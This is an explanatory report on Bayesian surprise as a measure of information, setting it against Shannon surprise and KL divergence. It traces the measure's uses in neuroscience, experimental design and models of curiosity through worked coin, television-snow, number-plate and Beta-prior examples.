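# Bayesian surprise as an information measure, from sensory neuroscience to decision theory

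## Beliefs, evidence and the basic measures of information

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observer learns from an observation. It compares the probabilities the observer gave to a set of hypotheses before the observation with the probabilities the observer gives them afterwards. The further apart they are, the larger the surprise, and it is zero if no probability changes. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, defined the measure in 2002. Neuroscientists have since used it to predict where people look and to interpret recordings of brain activity, and it also appears in models of curiosity and choice.

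Baldi already had a very successful measure of information available. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1948) founded information theory on the idea that an event carries more information the less probable it is. He was working on a problem for telephone and telegraph engineers, who have to build a line that can carry any message a sender might pick. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside at the start because it makes no difference to that job.

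An observer need not learn anything from an improbable event. Suppose a woman tosses a coin she knows is fair twenty times. Whatever sequence comes up had less than one chance in a million, yet she learns nothing new about the coin. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) gives the example of a person who opens the curtains on fresh snow after a forecast of warm sun. The surprise might come from the failed prediction, which Shannon's measure captures, or from having to trust the forecast less from now on, which Bayesian surprise captures.

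### Bayes' theorem and two kinds of coin

The "Bayesian" part is the rule for getting from the old probabilities to the new ones. Call a hypothesis M and an observation D. The observer starts with a prior, P(M), for each hypothesis, and knows how probable each hypothesis makes the observation, P(D|M), which statisticians call the likelihood. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the observation is in:

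P(M|D) = P(M) × P(D|M) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the prior. It is also the probability the observer assigned to D before seeing it, without knowing which hypothesis is true. Observing D therefore makes a hypothesis more probable if its likelihood is greater than P(D), and less probable if its likelihood is smaller. If D is equally probable under every hypothesis, the observer's beliefs do not change.

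A single coin toss can illustrate all the measures. The coin is either type A, which lands heads with probability 0.9, or type B, which is fair. An observer about to see one toss thinks the two types are equally likely, so each has a prior probability of 0.5. The overall probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the probability of tails is 0.3.

If the coin lands heads, belief in type A becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7 = 0.643. If it lands tails, it becomes 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.167. Tails changes the observer's belief much more because a type A coin rarely lands tails, while both types land heads fairly often.

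### How improbable, and how uncertain

Shannon surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what happened:

Shannon surprise = −log P(D)

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2 and in nats when it is natural, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. In the example, heads carries −log₂ 0.7 = 0.515 bits and tails −log₂ 0.3 = 1.737 bits. An event with probability 1 carries none. Because the measure is logarithmic, the surprises of independent events add when their probabilities multiply, so the twenty tosses of the fair coin carry exactly twenty bits in total. Linguists and many neuroscientists call the same quantity surprisal, although *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* (2026) points out that researchers also use the word loosely for violated expectations in general.

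Entropy is the average Shannon surprise over everything that could happen, each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is before learning the outcome. Shannon derived the formula from three requirements. Entropy should change smoothly with the probabilities, it should rise with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely, and if a choice is split into two successive choices, the total entropy should be the weighted sum of the individual entropies. Only this formula meets all three, apart from a constant that sets the unit. Shannon did not rely on this proof to justify the definition, which he thought was better justified by what could be done with it. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is highest when all are equally likely.

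The observer in the example has two uncertainties that are easy to confuse. Uncertainty about the type of coin is 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities, while uncertainty about how the toss will land is 0.881 bits. Entropy and Shannon surprise can both be calculated for the toss alone. To measure how much the toss changes what the observer believes about the coin, we need to compare those beliefs before and after the toss.

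### How far a belief has moved

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, compares two probability distributions over the same possibilities. For each possibility, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then average these logarithms using the first distribution as the weights:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log (p/q)

If a code is the shortest possible for outcomes that follow q, but the outcomes actually follow p, the divergence is the average number of extra bits the code uses per outcome compared with the shortest code for p.

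Bayesian surprise puts the posterior in the place of p and the prior in the place of q. For tails, belief in type A has fallen from 0.5 to 0.167 and belief in type B has risen from 0.5 to 0.833, so

0.167 × log₂(0.167/0.5) + 0.833 × log₂(0.833/0.5) = −0.264 + 0.614 = 0.350 bits.

The same sum for heads is 0.233 − 0.173 = 0.060 bits.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the toss | 0.7 | 0.3 |
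| Belief in type A after the toss | 0.643 | 0.167 |
| Shannon surprise, in bits | 0.515 | 1.737 |
| Bayesian surprise, in bits | 0.060 | 0.350 |

Individual terms in the sum can be negative, as the sums for heads and tails both show, but the total never is. This follows from the fact that the natural logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1. Applying this inequality to each ratio q/p and averaging with the weights p shows that −KL(p‖q) cannot exceed zero. The total is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This matters for a measure of learning because an observer who ends up less sure than before has still learned something. In *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, Baldi (2002) considered subtracting the entropy of the posterior from that of the prior, but rejected the idea because the difference can be positive or negative. In the coin example, the two calculations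 agree (entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.650 after tails, a drop of 0.350) only because the observer started from even odds.

A second useful property is that the KL divergence between prior and posterior does not depend on how a continuum of hypotheses is described, whereas the entropy of a continuous distribution does. For example, the possible biases of a coin can be described by the probability of heads or by the odds, and the KL divergence is the same in both descriptions.

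The KL divergence is not symmetric, however, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. After tails, weighting by the posterior gives 0.350 bits and weighting by the prior gives 0.424 bits. Both versions appear in the literature. From here on, "Bayesian surprise" means the posterior-weighted form, KL(posterior‖prior), unless otherwise noted.

### Why the two surprises come apart

Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise can rank outcomes differently, although both rank tails above heads in the table. Suppose the coin can also land on its edge, with probability 0.001 whichever type it is. An edge landing has a Shannon surprise of 9.97 bits, more than five times that of tails. But it is equally probable under both hypotheses, so belief in type A stays at 0.5 and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

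Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), used a case like this to argue against the common practice of treating outliers as the interesting part of a data stream. A detector that flags whatever is improbable under its best model would flag the edge landing, and anyone who then studied it for clues about the coin would be wasting their time. But if the observer were also considering a third hypothesis, say that the coin is unusually thick, the edge landing would support it strongly and the Bayesian surprise could be large. Bayesian surprise measures only changes in belief among hypotheses the observer is already considering.

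Two observers can also have the same Shannon surprise but learn different amounts. If a second observer is certain that the coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, both observers give tails a probability of 0.3 and have a Shannon surprise of 1.737 bits when it comes up. The first observer's belief changes by 0.350 bits, while the second's doesn't change because it was already certain. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that Bayesian surprise cannot be computed from Shannon surprise alone, because it depends on the whole distribution of belief and not just the forecast that the belief produces. They weight by the prior, but the point holds for either form.

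*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* shows that the two are still exactly related, as part of a model of curiosity and related emotions. Shannon surprise is the sum of Bayesian surprise and a remainder, which is the average of −log P(D|M) over the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. The remainder measures how improbable the observation still looks to someone who has already learned from it. For tails the split is 0.350 + 1.387 bits, and for heads 0.060 + 0.455. About four fifths of the Shannon surprise of tails is therefore due to chance and gives no information about the type of coin. For the edge landing all of it is due to chance, so an observer may learn nothing even from a rare event. Since the remainder cannot be negative when the outcomes are discrete, as here, Shannon surprise is an upper limit on Bayesian surprise in such cases,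 and so on how much the observer can learn.

Neither measure includes usefulness. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes Bayesian surprise as weighting the predictability of a stimulus by its usefulness or relevance, which seems too generous. Nothing in the formula refers to what the observer wants or could do, and Baldi treated relevance as a separate facet of information. A toss can shift beliefs about a coin even if nobody has bet on it, whereas the value of information for a decision depends on the choice being made.

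### Before the toss and after it

So far the toss has already happened. Often the question comes earlier: is this coin worth tossing, or this experiment worth running? The observer cannot know which surprise will result, but can average over the possibilities. Heads will bring 0.060 bits with probability 0.7, and tails 0.350 bits with probability 0.3:

0.7 × 0.060 + 0.3 × 0.350 = 0.147 bits

This average is the expected information gain, and it equals a quantity that information theorists reach by another road, the mutual information between the type of coin and the toss. Mutual information measures how strongly two uncertain things depend on each other. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

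I(M;D) = Σ P(M,D) log [P(M,D) / (P(M) P(D))]

The average Bayesian surprise equals the mutual information between M and D. Each Bayesian surprise is a sum of terms P(M|D) log [P(M|D)/P(M)], and averaging multiplies each term by P(D). Since P(D) × P(M|D) is the joint probability P(M,D), and the ratio P(M|D)/P(M) equals P(M,D)/[P(M)P(D)], each term becomes P(M,D) log [P(M,D)/(P(M)P(D))]. The sum of these terms over M and D is the mutual information.

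The numerical results also agree. The four joint probabilities are 0.45 for type A with heads, 0.05 for type A with tails, and 0.25 each for type B with heads and type B with tails. If type and outcome were independent, these would be 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15. The four terms of the sum are 0.163, −0.079, −0.121 and 0.184, which add up to 0.147 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the observer can also calculate it as the average reduction in uncertainty about the toss from knowing the type of coin. Uncertainty about the toss is 0.881 bits. Knowing the type would leave 0.469 bits for type A and 1 bit for type B, or 0.734 bits on average, which Shannon called the conditional entropy. The difference is again 0.147 bits. Shannon also proved that conditional entropy never exceeds the original entropy, so knowing one thing cannot, on average, leave an observer less certain about another,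 although a particular observation can.

The expected gain of 0.147 bits is an average that no single toss yields. Heads yields less than half of that and tails more than twice as much, so seven times out of ten the observer learns less than expected. The observer can calculate expected information gain before making an observation and use it to decide what to look at next, whereas realised surprise exists only once the observation has arrived. Both are commonly called "surprise".

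Cosmologists use the difference between expected and actual information gain to test whether two sets of measurements are consistent. *Quantifying Concordance in Cosmology* (2015) uses the conclusions from one set to forecast how much information the second should add if the same model describes both, then compares the forecast with the actual gain. A large difference suggests that the two sets may not fit together under that model. The size of the update alone would not reveal this, because new data can change a distribution greatly just by being more precise.

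Realised and expected gains also differ in that only realised gain depends on how a series of observations is grouped. Suppose the coin lands heads twice. An observer who updates after each toss has a Bayesian surprise of 0.060 bits and then 0.049, or 0.109 in all. An observer who sees both results at once ends with the same belief in type A, 0.764, but has a single surprise of 0.212 bits, almost double. Shannon surprise is 0.916 bits either way. Expected gain for two tosses is also the same either way, at 0.268 bits, with 0.147 from the first toss and 0.121 from the second. A figure for realised Bayesian surprise therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as a single observation, and an experimenter who computes it trial by trial is assuming that the participant's beliefs also change trial by trial.

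## How much a single observation tells, 1956 to 1999

Statisticians were using expected information gain decades before neuroscientists began arguing about how to score a single result. The British statistician Dennis Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, treated an experiment as one of Shannon's noisy communication channels. The parameter, the unknown quantity the experimenter wants to estimate, is the message sent, and the data are the signal received. The experimenter starts with a prior over the parameter and scores the experiment by how much the data should reduce uncertainty about it on average, which is the mutual information between parameter and data. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than reach a decision.

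Suppose someone with even odds on the two types of coin can toss the coin once, toss it twice, or send it to a laboratory whose test identifies the type correctly four times out of five. The expected gain is 0.147 bits from one toss, 0.268 from two tosses and 0.278 from the laboratory test, so the test is slightly better than two tosses. The planner needs only these averages, because the choice comes before there is any result to score. Two rules that score individual results differently but always have the same average will rank all experiments identically, so the planner can use either rule.

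The ranking usually depends on the prior. Lindley could compare some pairs of experiments without specifying a prior (two tosses are more informative than one for anyone not yet certain which type of coin it is). He contrasted this approach with David Blackwell's, which compares experiments by how well they serve decisions. In *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, Ginebra (2007) still found no general agreement on how to measure the information in an experiment, and proposed a minimal set of requirements. Any measure that meets them in effect measures how much the likelihood ratio varies between outcomes. For example, heads is 1.8 times as probable for a type A coin as for a fair one, and tails is a fifth as probable. If every outcome had a ratio of 1, as the coin landing on its edge does, the experiment would provide no information about the coin's type.

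### Scoring one neural response

Neuroscientists apply the same average to nerve cells. They present an animal with stimuli from a known set, record the cell's responses (the number of spikes in a short window, for example), and estimate how often each response goes with each stimulus. The stimulus serves as the hypothesis and the response as the observation. The observer sees only the response and has to infer the stimulus.

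Mutual information gives one number for the whole cell. It does not distinguish a cell whose responses each give a little information from one whose responses are mostly uninformative but occasionally identify the stimulus. Michele Bezzi (2006) points out in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* that Shannon's original theory does not specify how much information a single symbol carries.

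Michael DeWeese and Markus Meister took up the problem in *How to Measure the Information Gained from One Symbol* (1999). The scores of individual responses, weighted by how often each response occurs, ought to average to the mutual information. Unfortunately infinitely many scores do. DeWeese and Meister compared two of them, for a response r and stimuli s:

specific surprise = Σ p(s|r) log [p(s|r)/p(s)]

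specific information = H(S) − H(S|r)

Specific surprise is the KL divergence between posterior and prior, which Baldi would define as Bayesian surprise three years later. Bezzi traces it to Robert Fano's 1961 book on information theory. In 1995, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber rewarded learning programs for changes of belief. Specific information is how much the response reduces entropy.

The two measures agreed for the coin in the first section only because the observer began with even odds. An observer could instead begin 90% sure that the coin is type A.

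| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the toss | 0.86 | 0.14 | |
| Belief in type A after the toss | 0.942 | 0.643 | 0.9 |
| Specific surprise, in bits | 0.016 | 0.344 | 0.062 |
| Specific information, in bits | 0.149 | −0.471 | 0.062 |

Tails is the more informative result by one measure, but it carries negative information by the other, because the observer was nearly sure of the coin and tails doubled the uncertainty, from 0.469 bits to 0.940. Yet both rows average to the same expected gain. As Bezzi notes, any weighted average of the two rows does too, so there are infinitely many candidate measures.

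Specific information equals specific surprise plus Σ (posterior − prior) log prior. If the prior is uniform, log prior is the same for every hypothesis, so the extra term is zero. Here, observing tails moves 0.257 of the observer's belief from a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.9 to one with a prior probability of 0.1, so the extra term is −0.815 bits.

DeWeese and Meister considered scores that depend only on the distributions before and after an observation. They proved that specific surprise is the only such score that is never negative, and that specific information is the only one that adds up over successive observations.

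Among such scores with the same average, only KL divergence is never negative. Any other score differs from it by a term that is linear in the change of belief. When the change is tiny, KL divergence shrinks with the square of the change, while the linear term shrinks only in proportion to it. For some small change, the linear term would therefore outweigh KL divergence and make the score negative.

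If the score is always additive, its total over any series of observations depends only on the first and last beliefs. The score must then be the difference between the values of a single function at those two beliefs. If that function treats all hypotheses alike, only entropy gives the right average. No score of this kind can have both properties.

### Two tosses in a row

Suppose the same observer sees tails and then heads. Belief in type A goes from 0.9 to 0.643 and back up to 0.764.

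| Bits | Tails | Heads | Sum of the steps | Start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific surprise | 0.344 | 0.049 | 0.393 | 0.112 |
| Specific information | −0.471 | 0.152 | −0.319 | −0.319 |

The surprises of the two steps add up to more than three times the surprise of both tosses taken together, because the second toss partly reversed the first one's effect on the observer's beliefs. The sum can also be too small. In the first section's example, with even odds and two heads, it was about half the surprise of both tosses together. Specific information gives the same total however the observer divides up the evidence.

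DeWeese and Meister preferred specific information because they considered additivity the more basic property. Two observations should carry the same total information whether someone reads them together or one after the other. This matters for nerve cells because their spikes arrive in a stream. An experimenter can treat a tenth of a second of spikes as one response or as ten short ones, and a measure that isn't additive will give different totals for the same spikes. Neuroscientists have used specific surprise widely, but Bezzi also considers its lack of additivity its main drawback. With an additive measure, some responses carry negative information, which DeWeese and Meister accepted because a message can leave the receiver less sure than before.

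Baldi made the opposite choice in 2002, preferring a score that is never negative. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the score's purpose. Someone who wants to know how close the observer is to certainty needs the entropy, and after tails the observer is further from certainty. But the observer has also learned something important, that a confident belief was less secure than it looked, and this is a gain only when measured by specific surprise.

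Planners can ignore the dispute because expected gains do add up. Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the observer's beliefs at the start, after one toss and after two. Then

KL(p₂‖p₀) = KL(p₂‖p₁) + Σ p₂ log (p₁/p₀)

If the weights in the last term were p₁, it would be the surprise of the first toss and the steps would add exactly. Instead the weights are the beliefs held after the second toss, and in the example this cuts the term to less than a fifth. But before the second toss, the observer expects no change on average. Heads would take belief in type A from 0.643 to 0.764 and has a probability of 0.757, while tails would take it to 0.265 and has a probability of 0.243, and the weighted average of the two is 0.643 again. Averaging therefore turns p₂ back into p₁, and the discrepancy disappears. What remains is the chain rule for mutual information:

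I(M;D₁,D₂) = I(M;D₁) + I(M;D₂|D₁)

For the observer who starts at 0.9, the first toss has an expected gain of 0.062 bits and the second 0.053, for a total of 0.115. The 0.053 is an average over the two possible results of the first toss. The expected gain from the second toss is only 0.039 bits after heads but 0.141 after tails, because tails leaves the observer much less certain.

Negative information has continued to puzzle people. In *A Note About Negative Information* (2021), the cognitive scientist Todd Gureckis noticed that a table in one of his own papers gave a negative information gain for an observation that had widened the posterior. He wondered whether the paper was wrong, since information gain is related to mutual information, which is never negative. The entry could be negative because it was for a single observation, and only the average over possible observations has to be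 at least zero.

The terminology can also be confusing. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use "specific information" for the KL divergence, which DeWeese and Meister called surprise. Williams and Beer needed a score that cannot be negative because they define the information two sources share by taking the smaller of the two sources' scores for each outcome and averaging the results. Papers that build on their work use the same name, including *Partial Information Decomposition of Electronic Observables Along a Reaction Coordinate* (2026), which applies the method in chemistry. In this report, "specific information" always means the fall in entropy.

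### Which stimuli does a cell encode well?

In 2003 Daniel Butts asked how much information is associated with a particular stimulus, rather than a particular response. Because mutual information is symmetric, exchanging stimulus and response in the formula for specific information gives one possible measure, H(R) − H(R|s). Butts objected that this measures how well someone who knows the stimulus can predict the response, whereas the brain has the response and has to infer the stimulus.

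*Simple Measures of Visual Encoding vs. Information Theory*, a talk Butts gave at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, describes a cell with two equally common responses. The first leaves stimulus 1 and stimulus 2 equally likely, and the second occurs only with stimulus 1. Before any response, stimulus 1 has a probability of 0.75, and the uncertainty about the stimulus is 0.81 bits. The first response raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, so its specific information is −0.19 bits. The second removes all the uncertainty, so its specific information is 0.81 bits.

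With the roles exchanged, stimulus 2 scores a full bit because it always evokes the same response, while stimulus 1 scores only 0.08. Yet someone reading the cell can never be sure that stimulus 2 was present. Butts instead gave each stimulus the average specific information of the responses it evokes, which he called the stimulus-specific information. Stimulus 1 evokes the clear response two times out of three and scores 0.48 bits, while stimulus 2 scores −0.19. This reverses the ranking, although both pairs of scores average to the same mutual information of 0.31 bits. Like the specific information it averages, Butts's measure can be negative, as *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) also notes.

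Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, used the measure to ask which stimuli a sensory cell encodes best. Many such cells respond most to one preferred stimulus, say a line at a certain angle, and less as the angle moves away from it. One long-standing view held that a cell encodes its preferred stimulus best, because high firing rates stand out. Another held that it best encodes angles to either side, where the firing rate changes fastest and neighbouring angles are easiest to tell apart. In a model cell with little noise, the best-encoded angles were 37 degrees to either side of the preferred one, close to where the rate changes fastest. With four times the noise, the cell encoded the preferred angle best. Noise can push a firing rate to an intermediate value from above or below, but a very high rate is unlikely to come from anything but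 a stimulus near the preferred one. Two other information measures showed the same shift, so the conclusion does not depend on Butts's choice of measure.

The choice of measure does sometimes matter. Bezzi compared four measures on an idealised place cell, a cell in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in one particular spot. A rat runs along a track divided into six positions. The cell is silent in five of them and fires about 20 times a second in the sixth, with some variation from run to run. Under three of the measures, the sixth position is by far the most informative, as expected. The fourth measure, specific information, can give it the lowest value, even a negative one, because the cell's response varies there but is perfectly predictable elsewhere.

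The fourth measure in the comparison was the stimulus information density, which Bezzi and colleagues had proposed in 2002. It measures how well the response separates one stimulus from all the others taken as a single group.

| Measure for one stimulus | Never negative | Adds over parts of the response | Adds over parts of the stimulus | Averages to mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific surprise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
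| Specific information | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stimulus-specific information | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stimulus information density | Yes | Yes | Only in special cases | No |

Some authors describe specific surprise as additive and others do not because, as the two columns on additivity show, it adds over the variable it averages over but not over the one it holds fixed. In the table it holds the stimulus fixed, so it adds over parts of the response, such as firing rate and timing. In the coin example it holds the observation fixed, so it does not add over the two tosses. It would add over parts of the hypothesis if there were several, such as the type of coin and the mint that struck it.

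Bezzi concluded that the right measure depends on the question, and neuroscientists seem to choose measures that way in practice. Paris, Hubert and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly*, applied Butts's measure to 82 cells from rabbit retinas, each preferring one of four directions of motion. They chose it partly because it matched decoding performance for these cells more closely than other quantities did. In 439 of 648 groups of four cells, one for each preferred direction, the worst-encoded direction still had more than 80% of the average information, so there was little sign of blind spots between the preferred directions.

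### Locality

Three members of that team had meanwhile co-written an argument against Butts's measure. Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, list four properties that a score for one stimulus should have. One is completeness, which requires the scores to average to the mutual information. Fisher information, a common measure of how sharply the responses change when the stimulus changes slightly, fails this requirement. Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026) show why in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* by comparing two cells. The first cell's firing rate rises and then falls along a stimulus scale, while the second's rises throughout at the same steepness. Fisher information is the same for both cells at every point on the scale, but only the second cell's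 response also indicates which half of the scale the stimulus is in.

Requiring a measure to be positive rules out specific information and Butts's measure. Laquitaine and colleagues argue that a response can refine beliefs about the stimulus but cannot undo information. This argument is not very convincing as it stands, because an observer can end up less certain after an observation, as when the coin lands tails.

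Their better argument concerns signals that pass through a second stage. Processing a response cannot add information about the stimulus, and a score that is both positive and additive never rises for any stimulus when the response is processed. They tested this with a model cell that passes on the size of its input but drops the plus or minus sign. Specific information and Butts's measure both rose for some stimuli, as though dropping the sign had created information, while specific surprise did not rise for any.

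Additivity here means additivity over responses to a fixed stimulus, which is a weaker requirement than DeWeese and Meister's. It still rules out one of two measures that Laquitaine and colleagues derived from earlier work by Kong and colleagues (2024). Specific surprise meets this requirement and so lacks only the last of the four properties, locality.

Locality requires that a change in how the cell responds to one stimulus should barely change the scores of distant stimuli. Specific surprise fails this requirement because it compares the responses to one stimulus with the responses to all stimuli together. Butts's measure also fails, as does Kostal and D'Onofrio's 2018 version, which averages the specific surprise of the responses instead of their specific information. When Laquitaine and colleagues gave a model cell a second preferred stimulus, all the older decompositions changed across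 the whole range of stimuli.

Their own measure starts from Fisher information and repairs its short-sightedness by blurring. Take random noise z with variance 1, multiply it by √γ so that its variance becomes γ, and add it to the stimulus x. Then work out the Fisher information J that the responses carry about the blurred stimulus, and sum over every amount of blur from none to infinite:

I(x) = ½ ∫ E[J(x + √γ z)] dγ

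The formula is sensitive to fine differences between neighbouring stimuli when there is little blur, and to coarser ones when there is more. The result has all four properties and averages exactly to the mutual information. Laquitaine and colleagues used diffusion models, neural networks trained to remove noise from pictures, to compute it for images. For 49 simulated cells viewing handwritten digits, the information lay along the edges of the digits, where a small change in the picture most affects the inference from the responses, whereas Fisher information formed blobs at the cells' receptive fields.

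Laquitaine and colleagues did not prove that theirs is the only measure with these properties. Azeglio and colleagues came closer to such a proof a year later. They asked how the distances between stimuli, as judged from a cell's responses, should shrink when the stimuli are blurred. They showed that a few requirements on this shrinking determine the distances up to an overall scale. The 2025 measure follows directly from those distances. But the proof relies on requirements about distance, and it assumes a scale on which the blur is equal in all directions.

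Any version of locality needs such a scale to define which stimuli are far apart. Angles and images have one, but the two types of coin and most sets of rival hypotheses do not. Locality is also less attractive for measuring how much an observer learned from one result, because that should depend on everything the observer believed beforehand. For example, heads gives 0.060 bits of Bayesian surprise to an observer who thought the two types equally likely, but only 0.016 bits to one who was already 90% sure of type A.

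## Baldi's definition of 2002 and how to compute it

Baldi's main example is the "snow" on an analogue television without a signal, a flickering field of random dots that nobody watches for long. Yet no programme is more informative by Shannon's measure. If each of the 307,200 dots on a 640 by 480 screen is equally likely to be black or white, every frame carries 307,200 bits, the highest average possible for any source of black-and-white pictures that size. Snow would still be highly informative under a better model of ordinary television, because that model would also make snow very improbable.

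Baldi held the observed data fixed and averaged over all the models the observer has in mind, whereas Shannon's theory holds the model fixed and averages over all the data that might arrive. Suppose a television viewer gives one chance in a million to the signal failing. The first frame of snow makes a failure all but certain, which is a Bayesian surprise of about 20 bits. This seems reasonable, since snow can be a sign of a storm, an earthquake or (in Baldi's list) a military putsch. The second frame brings almost no surprise because the viewer now expects snow, although it carries another 307,200 bits of Shannon information.

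Number plates are a smaller-scale example of the same thing. A driver who sees a car with the number 3817 is not surprised, even though that number had a one in ten thousand chance. The number 1234 would be more striking. Suppose the driver thinks that 1% of owners choose their number and the rest are assigned one at random. Of the owners who choose, the driver thinks one in twenty pick 1234 and none pick 3817.

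| Number | Shannon surprise, in bits | Belief that the owner chose it | Bayesian surprise, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3817 | 13.3 | falls from 1% to 0 | 0.0145 |
| 1234 | 10.7 | rises from 1% to 83% | 4.90 |

Shannon surprise is higher for the dull number, but Bayesian surprise is more than 300 times higher for the striking one. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) draws the same distinction for statisticians.

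### Two identities

Both directions of the KL divergence have a simple relation to Shannon surprise, which follows from Bayes' theorem. Dividing the theorem by the prior and taking logarithms gives

log [P(M|D) / P(M)] = log P(D|M) − log P(D)

The left side is how far belief in one hypothesis has moved. The right side is how much better that hypothesis predicted the data than the observer did overall. To get a single number for all the hypotheses, we have to average, and the two forms of surprise take their weights from different beliefs. Averaging with the posterior gives

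KL(posterior‖prior) = −log P(D) − Σ P(M|D) [−log P(D|M)]

This rearranges the split in the first section, with Bayesian surprise as the Shannon surprise minus its posterior average over the models. Reversing the signs and averaging with the prior gives the form Baldi used in 2002:

KL(prior‖posterior) = Σ P(M) [−log P(D|M)] − [−log P(D)]

To compute surprise under Baldi's 2002 definition, take the Shannon surprise of the data under each model, average these values using the prior, and subtract the observer's own Shannon surprise. In the two-coin example, tails has a Shannon surprise of 3.322 bits for a type A coin and 1 bit for a fair coin. With even prior odds, the average is 2.161 bits. Subtracting the observer's own 1.737 bits leaves a Bayesian surprise of 0.424 bits.

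Adding the two identities cancels the observer's Shannon surprise and leaves the prior average minus the posterior average, which is 0.774 bits for tails. Baldi mentioned a symmetric version like this as an easy fix for anyone bothered by the asymmetry. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses this sum as its total information gain. It associates the prior-weighted part with recognising what caused an observation and the posterior-weighted part with learning from it.

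The identities are also useful in practice because they involve only likelihoods and averages, so one can use them without writing down the posterior density and comparing it with the prior point by point.

### A coin with an unknown bias

So far the coin has been one of two types, but more often an observer has no idea of a coin's bias, or of a treatment's success rate, and has to consider every value p between 0 and 1. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, Beta(a,b), with a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a+b), and Beta(1,1) is flat. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b, so the posterior is also a Beta distribution. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family, and Baldi restricted his exact results to such priors.

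The observer gives a success the probability a/(a+b). The prior average of −log p is ψ(a+b) − ψ(a), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The second identity then gives the surprise of a success:

KL(prior‖posterior) = log [a/(a+b)] + ψ(a+b) − ψ(a)

When a and b are whole numbers, the difference between the two digamma terms is 1/a + 1/(a+1) + … + 1/(a+b−1). Swapping a and b gives the surprise of a failure.

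An observer with the prior Beta(10,2) expects five successes in six trials. A success produces a surprise of −0.1823 + 1/10 + 1/11 = 0.0086 nats. A failure produces −1.7918 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) = 0.228 nats, about 27 times as much. An observer with the prior Beta(1000,200) expects the same success rate, but based on a hundred times as much evidence.

| Prior | Outcome | Shannon surprise, in nats | Prior-weighted form | Posterior-weighted form |
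|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10,2) | Success | 0.18 | 0.0086 | 0.0081 |
| Beta(10,2) | Failure | 1.79 | 0.228 | 0.189 |
| Beta(1000,200) | Success | 0.18 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| Beta(1000,200) | Failure | 1.79 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

A failure is equally improbable for both observers. The second observer's Bayesian surprise is about a hundred times smaller because one more failure hardly changes a tally of 1,200.

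As an observer keeps watching the same process, they move from the top half of the table towards the bottom half. After N trials, a success yields roughly (1−p)/(2pN) nats of surprise and a failure roughly p/(2(1−p)N). Weighted by how often each happens, the average is about 1/(2N) for any p. Baldi proved that surprise falls as 1/N for the Beta case and found the same rate for Gaussian measurements. This rate applies when the process stays the same. If the coin's bias can change suddenly, the observer needs a different model, and even the definition of the prior becomes debatable.

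### Measurements and counts

For measurements on a continuous scale, suppose the observer wants to know a quantity and each reading has Gaussian noise with a known variance σ². The prior is also Gaussian, with variance τ². Write r for τ²/σ², the observer's uncertainty relative to the noise. Write z for the prediction error divided by the size the observer expected it to have, √(σ² + τ²). The two forms are then

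KL(posterior‖prior) = ½ [log(1+r) + (z² − 1) × r/(1+r)]

KL(prior‖posterior) = ½ [r(1 + z²) − log(1+r)]

Suppose r is 1, meaning the observer is as uncertain as the instrument is noisy. A reading three times the expected error away from the prediction gives a surprise of 2.35 nats in the posterior-weighted form and 4.65 in the prior-weighted form. A reading exactly as predicted still gives 0.10 and 0.15 nats, because it makes the observer more confident. The observer expects z² to average 1, so the second term of the posterior-weighted form averages zero and the expected information gain is ½ log(1+r), or 0.35 nats.

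Some researchers consider it a defect that even a perfect prediction can produce Bayesian surprise. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that the KL divergence is zero if beliefs don't change, but that in practice they nearly always do, if only because data that confirm an expectation also narrow it. It proposes a measure called Antithesis, which counts only increases in the probability of outcomes that were previously unexpected. Counting the narrowing is probably better for measuring learning, since confirming a prediction has some value, but someone who wants an alarm may prefer to leave it out.

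Under both Gaussian formulas, surprise also grows without limit as the prediction error grows. *Modeling the arousal potential* argues that this is unrealistic for people, whose mental resources are limited, and adds a flat component to the likelihood. Surprise then rises with the error, peaks and falls again. This makes sense even without limited resources. If a bathroom scale shows 900 kilograms, it is probably faulty, and the reading provides almost no information about the owner's weight.

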